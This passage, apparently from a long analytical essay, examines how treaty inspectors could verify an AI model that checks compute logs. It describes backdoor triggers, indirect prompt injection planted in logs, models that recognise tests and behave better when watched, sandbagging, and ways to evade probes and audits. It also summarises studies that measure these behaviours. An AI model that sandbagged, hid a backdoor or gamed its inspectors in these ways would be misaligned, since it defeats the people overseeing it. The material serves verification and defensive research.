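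A single log of that length could contain every token in the vocabulary, and about 100,000 logs could contain every possible pair, but covering every sequence of three would take 10 billion logs. An inspector could therefore rule out one-token triggers and, with more effort, two-token triggers, provided that the trigger works anywhere in a log and among meaningless text. Anyone planting a backdoor would choose a longer trigger. The trigger also need not be a fixed sequence. It could be a certain interval between the start times of two jobs, which no list of token sequences would cover.

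Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets don't cover. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can build a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. A clean result from 10,000 tests is therefore good evidence that the model rarely makes accidental errors on such logs, but almost no evidence that it hasn't been sabotaged.

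### Why the test records are hard to get

Even for accidental errors, the bound applies to real logs only if the test logs resemble them. The host can make good dummy logs because it has real ones to imitate. The inspector may be able to borrow logs from AI developers in its own country and edit violations into them, but the host's data centres may use different chips, software and naming conventions.

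The inspector will therefore ask the host for samples. The host may refuse, because even a log with the sensitive entries removed can show how many chips the host has and how it divides work among them. Even if the host agreed, the inspector couldn't fully rely on the samples, since a host that had planted a trigger would leave it out.

Warhead inspectors have a harder version of this problem. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that radiation detectors are traditionally tested by measuring a source that the detector's designer doesn't know. For a warhead detector, the source would have to contain several kilograms of nuclear material, and the test would have to happen in the host's facility. They think it possible, "although not simple", to make sources that the host owns and the inspector trusts,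 but they struggle to see how an inspector could place one in the detector without the host knowing which one it was. As an alternative, they suggest using a pulse generator to imitate the signals from a source, which would test everything except the detectors themselves. They caution that the host may severely limit testing on site, and they knew of no comprehensive study of what tests it could allow.

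Invented logs have a weakness similar to the pulse generator's, since they test everything except how the model responds to a real log. Other parts of the problem are easier with software. If the host lets a copy of the model leave the country, the inspector can test it at home, where the host can't see which log is loaded. The host might also release logs from old training runs whose details no longer matter. The inspector could choose among them at random and add made-up violations.

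### Models that recognise tests

Unrealistic records may also show the model that it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Later research has made it hard to maintain Cen and Alur's claim that the results of black-box AI audits are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. Cen and Alur contrast AI systems with human hiring managers, who can misreport their preferences during an audit.

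In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) revisit a measurement of evaluation awareness that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. They studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves well, the share of samples in which it wrote that this might be a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of the training included no such tests. On tests of engineering skill, the share stayed at zero. This is mildly reassuring, because reading logs for oversized runs is more like engineering than like a test of honesty. However, a broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight grew on both kinds of test, and the same growth appears in more recent training runs.

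A model's awareness that it is being tested also affects its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn also asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of samples, in which the model may have recognised the test without writing that it had.

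Some evidence suggests this happens often. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on tests by the AI company Anthropic, gives figures for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In 6.5% of turns, the model's internal activity indicated awareness of being tested that its text did not mention. Awareness appeared in both the activity and the text in only 0.3% of turns, and in the text alone in 0.8%. A tester with black-box access would have missed most of these cases. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5, again not always put into words. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed more awareness in words than earlier models did.

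*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest did best in each of the three commercial families. The four open-weight models, the type most likely to end up in the sealed room, scored 0.78 to 0.81. These figures probably overstate what models notice without being asked, unless some models concealed what they knew.

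In the same experiments, all the judging models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. Replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove the difference. Test logs that an inspector generates with a language model might likewise have a recognisable style throughout.

Better test material seems possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Logs may be easier to imitate than conversations because they consist mostly of numbers. But Hobbhahn found that realistic details can make a model suspect a test if it holds false beliefs. For example, some models are confused about the date and take the correct one as a sign that the situation is a test.

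If a model recognises only some of the tests, the statistics are weaker but not worthless. Suppose a model is careful only when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of them. Then only 2,000 of the 10,000 tests show how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. If it recognises 99%, only 100 tests count and the bound is 3%.

A saboteur would probably not rely on this ability, because a job name chosen by the host is a much more dependable trigger. Evaluation awareness is more of a concern with models that nobody has tampered with, which may perform better in tests than in actual work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that the absence of observed failures in OpenAI's own tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

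### Instructions hidden in the host's records

A host can also try to get a false verdict from a model that hasn't been tampered with. The host writes the logs, so it can include instructions to approve them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and don't always distinguish the two. The attack doesn't change the weights both sides approved, so comparing hashes won't detect it.

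Rowstron considers this the only attack open to the host in his design. Besides the signed transcript, he suggests that the inspector use some of its questions to search for planted text, which the host cannot remove once the session has started. If the host's server leaves a file out of the search results and the model later opens that file, the software can detect the mismatch and stop the audit. The weakness is that the inspector must ask these questions of the same model that is reading the planted text.

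*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement, from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The attackers had to make a model take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

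Dziemian and colleagues caution that their rules favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. A host under a treaty would have similar advantages, because it would know the questions and that it needed the answer "true". It also wouldn't have to hide the attack from the inspector, because the output gate removes everything except the one-word answer.

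The rates per attempt also understate the risk from an attacker who can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 600 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, 34 attempts would be enough. A host with its own copy of the model could make these attempts in private and put only a successful text in its logs. Without a copy, it would have to practise on another model, and that would be less dependable. Some attack strategies in the competition worked across several model families, but the organisers also collected 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, that worked on none of the closed ones.

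Newer results are mixed. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average according to a judging model, and in 15.4% according to an automatic check. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only 3.2% of runs because a spending limit had cut the runs short, and *INFUSE* warns against reading the figure as robustness. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. That is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so two governments could not download one and install it in a sealed room.

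The inspector can include hidden instructions in its own test logs and count how often they work. The 3/n bound then applies only to the kinds of instruction the inspector thought of, and the host will look for others.

A more dependable defence is to limit the text the model reads. Before the model reads a log, a small program could convert it into a table of start times, end times and chip counts, with a serial number in place of each job name. This would remove most places where someone could put instructions to the model, along with any trigger in a job name. But it would also remove names and notes that might show that several small jobs were really one large run. If the table alone is enough to judge compliance, the two states don't need a language model for that question, because an ordinary program can add up the numbers.

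## Retraining a copy to bring out hidden behaviour

In the illustration, suppose the host adapted the verifier model, and the inspector's tests show that it misses 30% of the large runs recorded as several small jobs. The model may be unable to recognise such runs, or the host may have trained it to recognise them and answer "true" anyway. Researchers call the second case sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability. The inspector often can't distinguish sandbagging from inability through queries alone.

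With fine-tuning access, the inspector can briefly train a disposable copy of the model on a few logs labelled with the correct answers, then test it again. A few examples rarely teach a model a difficult skill, but they are often enough to bring out one it already has. A sharp rise in detection therefore suggests that the model already had the skill but was not fully using it.

In 2024, researchers built the first test cases, "password-locked" models that do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that fine-tuning reliably restored the ability without the password. They matched its results on eleven such models by editing the models' internal activity instead, but still rate fine-tuning the most reliable weight-changing method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability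 via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach.

### The test on the training logs

Suppose the inspector writes 16 labelled logs, half of them with a split run, and trains the copy on them. The inspector then tests both the host's original model and the retrained copy on 600 new logs, 300 with a split run and 300 compliant. The original catches 210 of the 300 violations, and the copy catches 285.

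The inspector should first check whether false alarms on the compliant logs have also risen, since the copy may just have learned to answer "false" more often.

Even a real improvement may only mean that the copy learned the task. Perhaps the host's adaptation never covered split runs, and the 16 examples showed the model what to look for. To check this, the inspector gives the same training to a model it knows nobody has tampered with. It can make one by adapting its own copy of the open-weight base model on invented logs until it misses about as many split runs as the host's model does. This would be better than using the base model unchanged, which hasn't learned to read logs and may gain more from any example.

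The table shows two possible results, with invented figures.

| Model | Violations caught before | Violations caught after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's model | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| Clean model, if the host's model was holding back | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Clean model, if the examples taught the task | 70% | 94% | 24 points |

In the first case, the host's model gained 21 points more than the clean one. With 300 violations in each measurement, chance could account for a difference of up to about nine points, so a 21-point difference would be good evidence of hidden ability. It would not prove intent, because a clumsy adaptation can also suppress an ability that a little training restores. The inspector may not need to prove intent, since it can refuse the model either way.

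### The auditing games

The most realistic trial of this approach is a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tasks they sandbagged on, without knowing how the red team had made them. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every harmless model, and give clear evidence for its accusations.

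The blue team did fairly well in a trial round with simple models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of the two sandbaggers, gave the other a 49% chance of being one, and accused none of the harmless models. The red team had trained the one that was caught on answers from a model told to make mistakes, some of which were blatant, such as subtracting 1 from a number for no reason. For the final game, the red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a real, much smaller model so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits.

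| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion without training | Blue team's suspicion with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded with idle layers to look large | 95% | 95% |

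In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but it could not train anything. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

Most of the errors came from black-box methods. The blue team tried 16 extra prompts, including psalms and orders to perform badly, reasoning that a psalm shouldn't make an honest model better at programming. But unrelated prompts sometimes improved the harmless models, and some of those models improved more than Cedar did. Reading the answers turned up a great deal that looked suspicious in the harmless models but nothing in Cedar. Probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations, did better and pointed to Cedar on many tasks. However, they also reacted to double negatives,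 and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each model and task they tested, they looked for a question that the model usually got wrong and Claude Opus 4 usually got right. They trained the model on one correct solution to that question for up to 64 passes and kept the version that scored best. They used a single example, hoping that harmless models would gain little from it.

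The training exposed Cedar, whose scores jumped on several tasks. It also lowered the team's suspicion of Maple, but the final score was still only two out of five. The team ran out of time before training Yew at all, or training any model on the hacking puzzles, the only task on which Oak sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one example from the hacking puzzles, and its score rose from 28% to 64%. They believe this would have convinced the blue team, though by then they knew which model to suspect.

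Retraining also raised false alarms. Baobab gained ten points on a set of science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The small reference model, which the team knew to be harmless, gained ten points on reasoning puzzles. Baobab's tic-tac-toe score rose from 28% to 98% because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning game from its example. A test on training logs could go wrong in the same way. For example, if every split run in both the examples and the test logs used 64 chips per job, the copy would learn to look for the number 64.

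### What the clean-model control adds

The best control would have been the published models the red team had started from, but the rules of the game did not allow the blue team to work out which ones they were. The reference model it could use was much smaller than most of the suspect models. Two governments using an open-weight base model would both know where it came from, so they could use the original as the control.

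After the game, Taylor and colleagues gave the same one-example training to Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which both Cedar and Oak were made. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Task | Cedar | Oak | Clean original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 31 → 59 | 28 → 64 | 57 → 63 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 75 → 92 | 80 → 87 | 89 → 91 |
| Science questions | 37 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 50 → 55 |
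| Programming | 44 → 53 | 53 → 59 | 48 → 50 |

This control makes the sandbagging much easier to see. On the hacking puzzles, Oak gained 36 points and the clean model gained six. On the science questions, where Oak was not sandbagging, both gained five. Some ambiguity remains because Oak also gained seven points on the reasoning puzzles, where it had not sandbagged, while the clean model gained two. The red team's training had probably damaged Oak slightly. An inspector would need to set a threshold in advance, and one high enough to avoid flagging Oak on the reasoning puzzles would miss mild sandbagging.

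The size of the gain is also a poor guide to how much a model was hiding. With its password, Oak scored 41% on the hacking puzzles, 13 points above its normal score, but the training added 36 points. Keeping the best-scoring version inflates every gain a little, so the inspector should apply the same selection to the control.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. Their study had only one blue team and ten models across the two rounds, too few to estimate a detection rate.

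They conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train it away before testing dangerous abilities. The inspector could likewise demand that the retrained copy replace the host's model. But the inspector would then be the last party to have sole control of the model, and under Brotz's rule the host would become the opposing party. To avoid this, the two sides could do the final training together on examples both have approved.

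### Model tampering tests

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testing with inputs can only give a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because some untried input might produce worse behaviour. They propose testing models under greater stress than the models will meet in use, as engineers do with buildings. For a language model, this means changing the weights or internal activity as well as the prompts.

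Researchers took 65 versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama model in which developers had tried to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, and attacked each with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. One suppression method had cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it to 38%, and the best tampering attack to 71%. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

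The training was light, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight suppression methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. The models more likely had this knowledge already than learned it from the examples. Some of the examples were biology papers and could have taught them something new, but one step seems too little to teach that much biology.

This supports the inspector's reasoning that a little training can reveal behaviour that prompts don't. The evidence is indirect, because Che and colleagues studied suppressed knowledge in one family of models, not false verdicts about records. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many of these attacks and defences in a common toolkit, which could save two governments some work. Its standard scores measure harmful answers and general ability, so the governments would have to add their own tests for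 missed violations.

One suppression method in the experiments resisted most of the fine-tuning, but it left the models barely fluent, and no inspector would accept a verifier model in that state. More recent test models resist without such obvious damage. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier sandbagging models gave way even to training on unrelated text, while their own model withstood some kinds of retraining and kept its abilities. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models could also resist reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good attempts instead of showing it correct answers. The inspector wrote the logs, so it can show the model correct answers and use ordinary fine-tuning.

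### What a null result leaves open

A backdoored verifier model is the reverse of a password-locked one, because it performs badly only when a log contains the trigger. On other logs it already performs well, so the inspector's test has no hidden ability to bring out. None of the 16 training logs or 600 test logs contains the trigger, so the backdoor can survive the training without affecting any of the scores.

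The auditing games offer some evidence that hidden behaviour can be narrow enough for training on other tasks to miss it. Cedar sandbagged broadly, so training it on one science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. Training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. During the game, the blue team trained Oak on two such tasks, saw no improvement and lowered its suspicion from 93% to 49%. Taylor and colleagues also cite earlier research in which undesired behaviour persisted through later training.

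The inspector should therefore train and test separately on each kind of violation it can think of. If the host's model reliably reports single oversized runs but ignores split ones, training on examples of single runs may not reveal the problem. The inspector can't do the same for triggers it doesn't know, and guessing them is impractical because, as with testing by query, there are far too many possibilities to try.

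A null result may also mean only that the training was done badly. Taylor and colleagues had to tune the learning rate by hand for each model, and they caution that examples written by one model may disrupt the way another reasons. To check the training, the inspector can confirm that the copy now answers the training examples correctly. The inspector can also take its own clean adaptation, train it to hide its ability to find split runs, and test whether the procedure brings the ability back. If it doesn't, a null result on the host's model is very little evidence that the model has no hidden ability.

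### Whose machines do the training

The host may offer the training through an interface, without giving the inspector the weights. The newer methods that edit internal activity, however, need the weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that fine-tuning already works for anyone who has them.

The drawback is that the host sees every example, so it learns which forms of cheating the inspector knows about and can work out which ones the inspector has overlooked. The host can also falsify the result, and it has a strong incentive to make the gain small. It could skip the training, train too gently, or answer the questions with a different model.

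The inspector can catch a host that skips the training. It could add a few training examples that teach an invented rule, such as that jobs on a fictional type of chip count double, and then check that the copy applies the rule. This would show that some model learned from the examples, but the inspector would have to establish separately that it was a copy of the model meant for the sealed room.

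If the inspector trains the copy on its own machines, it avoids these problems, but the host faces new ones. The inspector then holds the weights, including any traces they retain of real logs that the host used in the adaptation. It could also discredit the host's model by training the copy on thousands of examples, reporting that it used 16, and presenting the large gain as proof of sandbagging. The host should insist on receiving the examples and settings afterwards so that it can repeat the training. A third option is to train the copy on a machine that both sides supervise, which prevents most of this cheating but still reveals the examples to the host.

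| | Interface run by the host | Inspector's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| What the host reveals | Answers of the retrained copy | The weights, and possibly traces of its logs |
| What the inspector reveals | All its examples and test logs | Nothing, until it has to back up an accusation |
| Who could falsify the result | The host, by hiding a gain | The inspector, by inventing one |

Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle for a government. Taylor and colleagues trained their models, several of them with about 70 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in one server. By a rough calculation, 64 training passes over 16 logs of 100,000 tokens each would take such a server about a working day per model. Testing takes longer. Running 600 logs through both the host's model and the clean one, before and after training, requires 2,400 questions, which would take one machine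 one and a half to four days at the speed of Rowstron's prototype. The inspector would have to repeat this for every kind of violation.

### Why the host learns little about leakage

Retraining does little to help a host that is worried about leaks. The inspector's test works because questions about violations have correct answers, so a model that was holding back will score better once training brings out its ability. A model rigged to leak may already answer most questions correctly and use its occasional "unsure" or "error" answers to send secrets. The host doesn't know the code behind those answers, so it can't write training examples of it. It could train a copy to reveal an invented encryption key, but a clean model would learn to do that too, so the result wouldn't show whether the original was rigged.

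Further training might disrupt a hidden code by accident, but the host could not confirm that it had. If the host put the retrained copy into service, the inspector would have to start its own checks again.

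## Inspecting the weights and internal activity

Retraining a copy does little against a backdoor with an unknown trigger. With white-box access, the inspector can look for the backdoor directly in the 70 billion weights of the host's model and in the activations recorded while the model reads a log. If the host planted a rule such as "answer 'true' when a job has this name", the weights must contain that rule in some form, though not as a line of code.

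*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a model to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training examples and changes their target answers so that the model agrees with the user. If a user now starts with the phrase and suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru, the model agrees. Without the phrase, the model still gets about 88% of the test questions right, as before.

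### Comparing the weights with the public base model

The base model is public, so the inspector can subtract its weights from those of the host's model. Reading both files at one gigabyte a second takes under five minutes.

A difference between the host's model and the base model doesn't prove tampering, since the host was supposed to adapt the model. The comparison is more useful if the host has declared how it did so. If it says it trained only the last 20 layers, all the others should match the base model bit for bit. The inspector can also check a claim that the host used a low-rank adapter, a common form of fine-tuning. One layer might contain a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or 67 million. An adapter of rank 64 can change every one of them, but it does so through only about a million independent numbers, which gives the differences a structure the inspector can test for, allowing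 for rounding. Changes that don't fit the declaration would suggest tampering or poor record-keeping. This check is based on arithmetic, not on trials with verifier models, and the host can evade it by training a backdoor into the declared adapter. The comparison also can't reveal anything the developer put into the base model.

The inspector can instead run the same text through both models and compare the activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues (2025) gave the differences in activations to a language model, which inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than it could by questioning the fine-tuned model. The inspector already knows that the subject for the host's model is training logs. It needs a detail, such as one job name, which is harder to get.

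### Reading the internal activity

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a formula that turns this list into a single score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and whoever builds the probe fits the w's and b to labelled examples. The inspector could record the activations for its pairs of compliant and violating logs and fit a probe that gives the violating ones high scores. If a log then scores high and the model answers "true", the model has probably detected the violation without reporting it. This would help distinguish sandbagging from inability, but not conclusively, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

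*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which probes detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The probes worked even when the researchers fitted them to general examples that did not contain the trigger. But a probe with an AUROC of 99% still misses about 17% of bad cases if the inspector accepts false alarms on 1% of good ones and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

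These probes react to a trigger in the text, and the inspector has no text containing the trigger before the model is used. A probe might therefore be more useful running alongside the model in the sealed room, on the real logs. When the probe fired, the output gate could change the answer to "unsure", which would not raise the limit of 80 bits per session. If the probe fired falsely on 1% of answers, about one session in three would have at least one false alarm. This arrangement is untested, and a host that knew the probe could train its model to evade it.

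Some backdoors evade probes without any such training. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open-weight model, planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that after the phrase, probes for language still classified the model's activity as English through the middle and late layers. The signal to switch was in a part of the activations that the probes did not measure.

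Other detectors may cover some of these cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested one that does not depend on activation patterns. The detector perfectly separated triggered from ordinary inputs on a model built to fool activation-based detectors. On a simple, well-learned trigger, all the methods compared had an AUROC above 0.94. Like the probes, these detectors need the trigger to be in the input.

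A probe answers a question that the inspector has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant for an inspector who doesn't know what to ask. It is a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Almost every f is zero. Researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it most, and the inspector gets a list of these names for each token. On a training log, the inspector would expect features for dates and chips but would look into one for passwords. The company Goodfire has published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, so two states that chose this base model would not have to train their own. They would still have to check that the features fit after the adaptation.

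Two related tools turn a model's internal activity into text. The logit lens converts the activity at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language.

### Steering the model

Steering changes the internal activity instead of reading it. The inspector records the activations for honest replies and for dishonest ones, and takes the difference between them, v. It then adds a multiple of v to the activations a while the model works:

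a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The steered model gives an ordinary reply, which the inspector compares with the model's reply without steering. If the model calls a log compliant but reports a violation when steered towards honesty, the inspector has a reason to investigate but not yet proof, because steering can also make an honest model give false answers.

### Searching for the trigger

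The inspector can also search for the trigger itself. It takes a log with a violation, to which the model correctly answers "false", and looks for a piece of text that changes the answer to "true" when inserted. Gradients estimate how much each possible token change would raise the probability of "true". A program tests the most promising changes and repeats the process. This avoids trying all 10^50 sequences of ten tokens, but it works only if the probability of "true" rises a little as the text gets closer to the trigger. If the host has trained the model to respond only to the exact trigger, the gradients can't guide the search.

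The search can also succeed on a clean model. Untampered models have odd inputs that lead them to a wrong answer too, so finding a text that works doesn't prove that anybody planted it. One solution comes from a detector for image classifiers called Neural Cleanse. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it looks for the smallest change to an image that produces each possible answer, and flags the model if one answer needs an unusually small change. The inspector could likewise compare the shortest text that fools the host's model with the shortest one that fools the inspector's own clean adaptation.

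Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training examples, which may include the ones that taught the backdoor. The scanner tries to extract these examples, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies.

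These are the best published figures for the inspector's problem, since a backdoor that always produces "true" has a fixed output. But the largest model tested had 14 billion weights, a fifth as many as the one in the illustration. Also, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the 95% standard used for the query tests, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

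The scanner also depends on the trigger turning up in what the model writes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor for obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. A scoring method based on comparing models ranked that text second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. The text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the backdoor, but an investigator who noticed it would have known roughly where to look.

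### Testing the tools in AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, is a set of 56 models for comparing tools like these. Sheshadri and colleagues made all of them from Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the basis for Cedar and Oak in the auditing games. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

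The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide it. The milder version of this training had the models imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter version also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

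The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most settings, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. It investigated each model 16 times in each setting, or 896 times per tool.

| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
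|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with help | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply begun by the investigator, with help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

"With help" means another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool and ran them all. These three tools did best, and none of them needs the weights.

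The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points for the strictly trained models. Activation oracles and steering towards confession worked best, each beating plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

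The tools' success rates varied widely with how the models had been trained, which the averages don't show. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but its overall rate of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on those trained on conversations. On the strictly trained models among the latter, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A host that wanted to rig a verifier model would probably train it on examples of logs with false answers, which are closer to conversations than to documents, and also train it to hide what it had learned. The inspector should therefore expect results nearer to the lower figures.

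One of the 14 behaviours is quite close to rubber-stamping. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, with help, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained so many of them. In the milder training group, this exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. The inspector could similarly remove the output gate, have the host's model write training logs and look for recurring job names.

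### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator much. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used the tool. Working alone, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the tool reliably exposed when another model wrote the prompts.

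At other times the tool misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these up instead of continuing its own questioning. Investigators that read the Petri reports questioned the suspect model about a third as often as those without them, and half of those with the reports used their questions to pursue theories taken from them, such as that the model was motivated by self-preservation.

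The investigator could also have the right evidence and fail to interpret it. With the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. It did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Features for regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in eight of 16 runs, compared with one by plain chat and 14 with activation oracles.

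A government would use stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5, including newer models and human specialists, and would give them weeks to work. Many of the failures were the investigator's own, so the success rates would probably rise. Sheshadri and colleagues think that well-packaged tools may also matter less as investigators improve. White-box tools could gain the most, because their output is noisy and takes judgement to interpret, but that is a guess. The table shows which tools help a weak investigator, so it is not a good reason for a treaty to withhold the weights.

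Other features of AuditBench probably made the task easier than a treaty inspection. The researchers trained each behaviour in directly, and they suspect that such behaviours are easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. Several of the behaviours also appear in ordinary conversation, unlike a backdoor with a secret trigger. The investigator was also allowed ten guesses, but an inspector that made nine false accusations would have trouble convincing the host that a tenth was true. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

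### What cryptographers have proved

Better tools will find more backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that for some models no practical tool can find them all.

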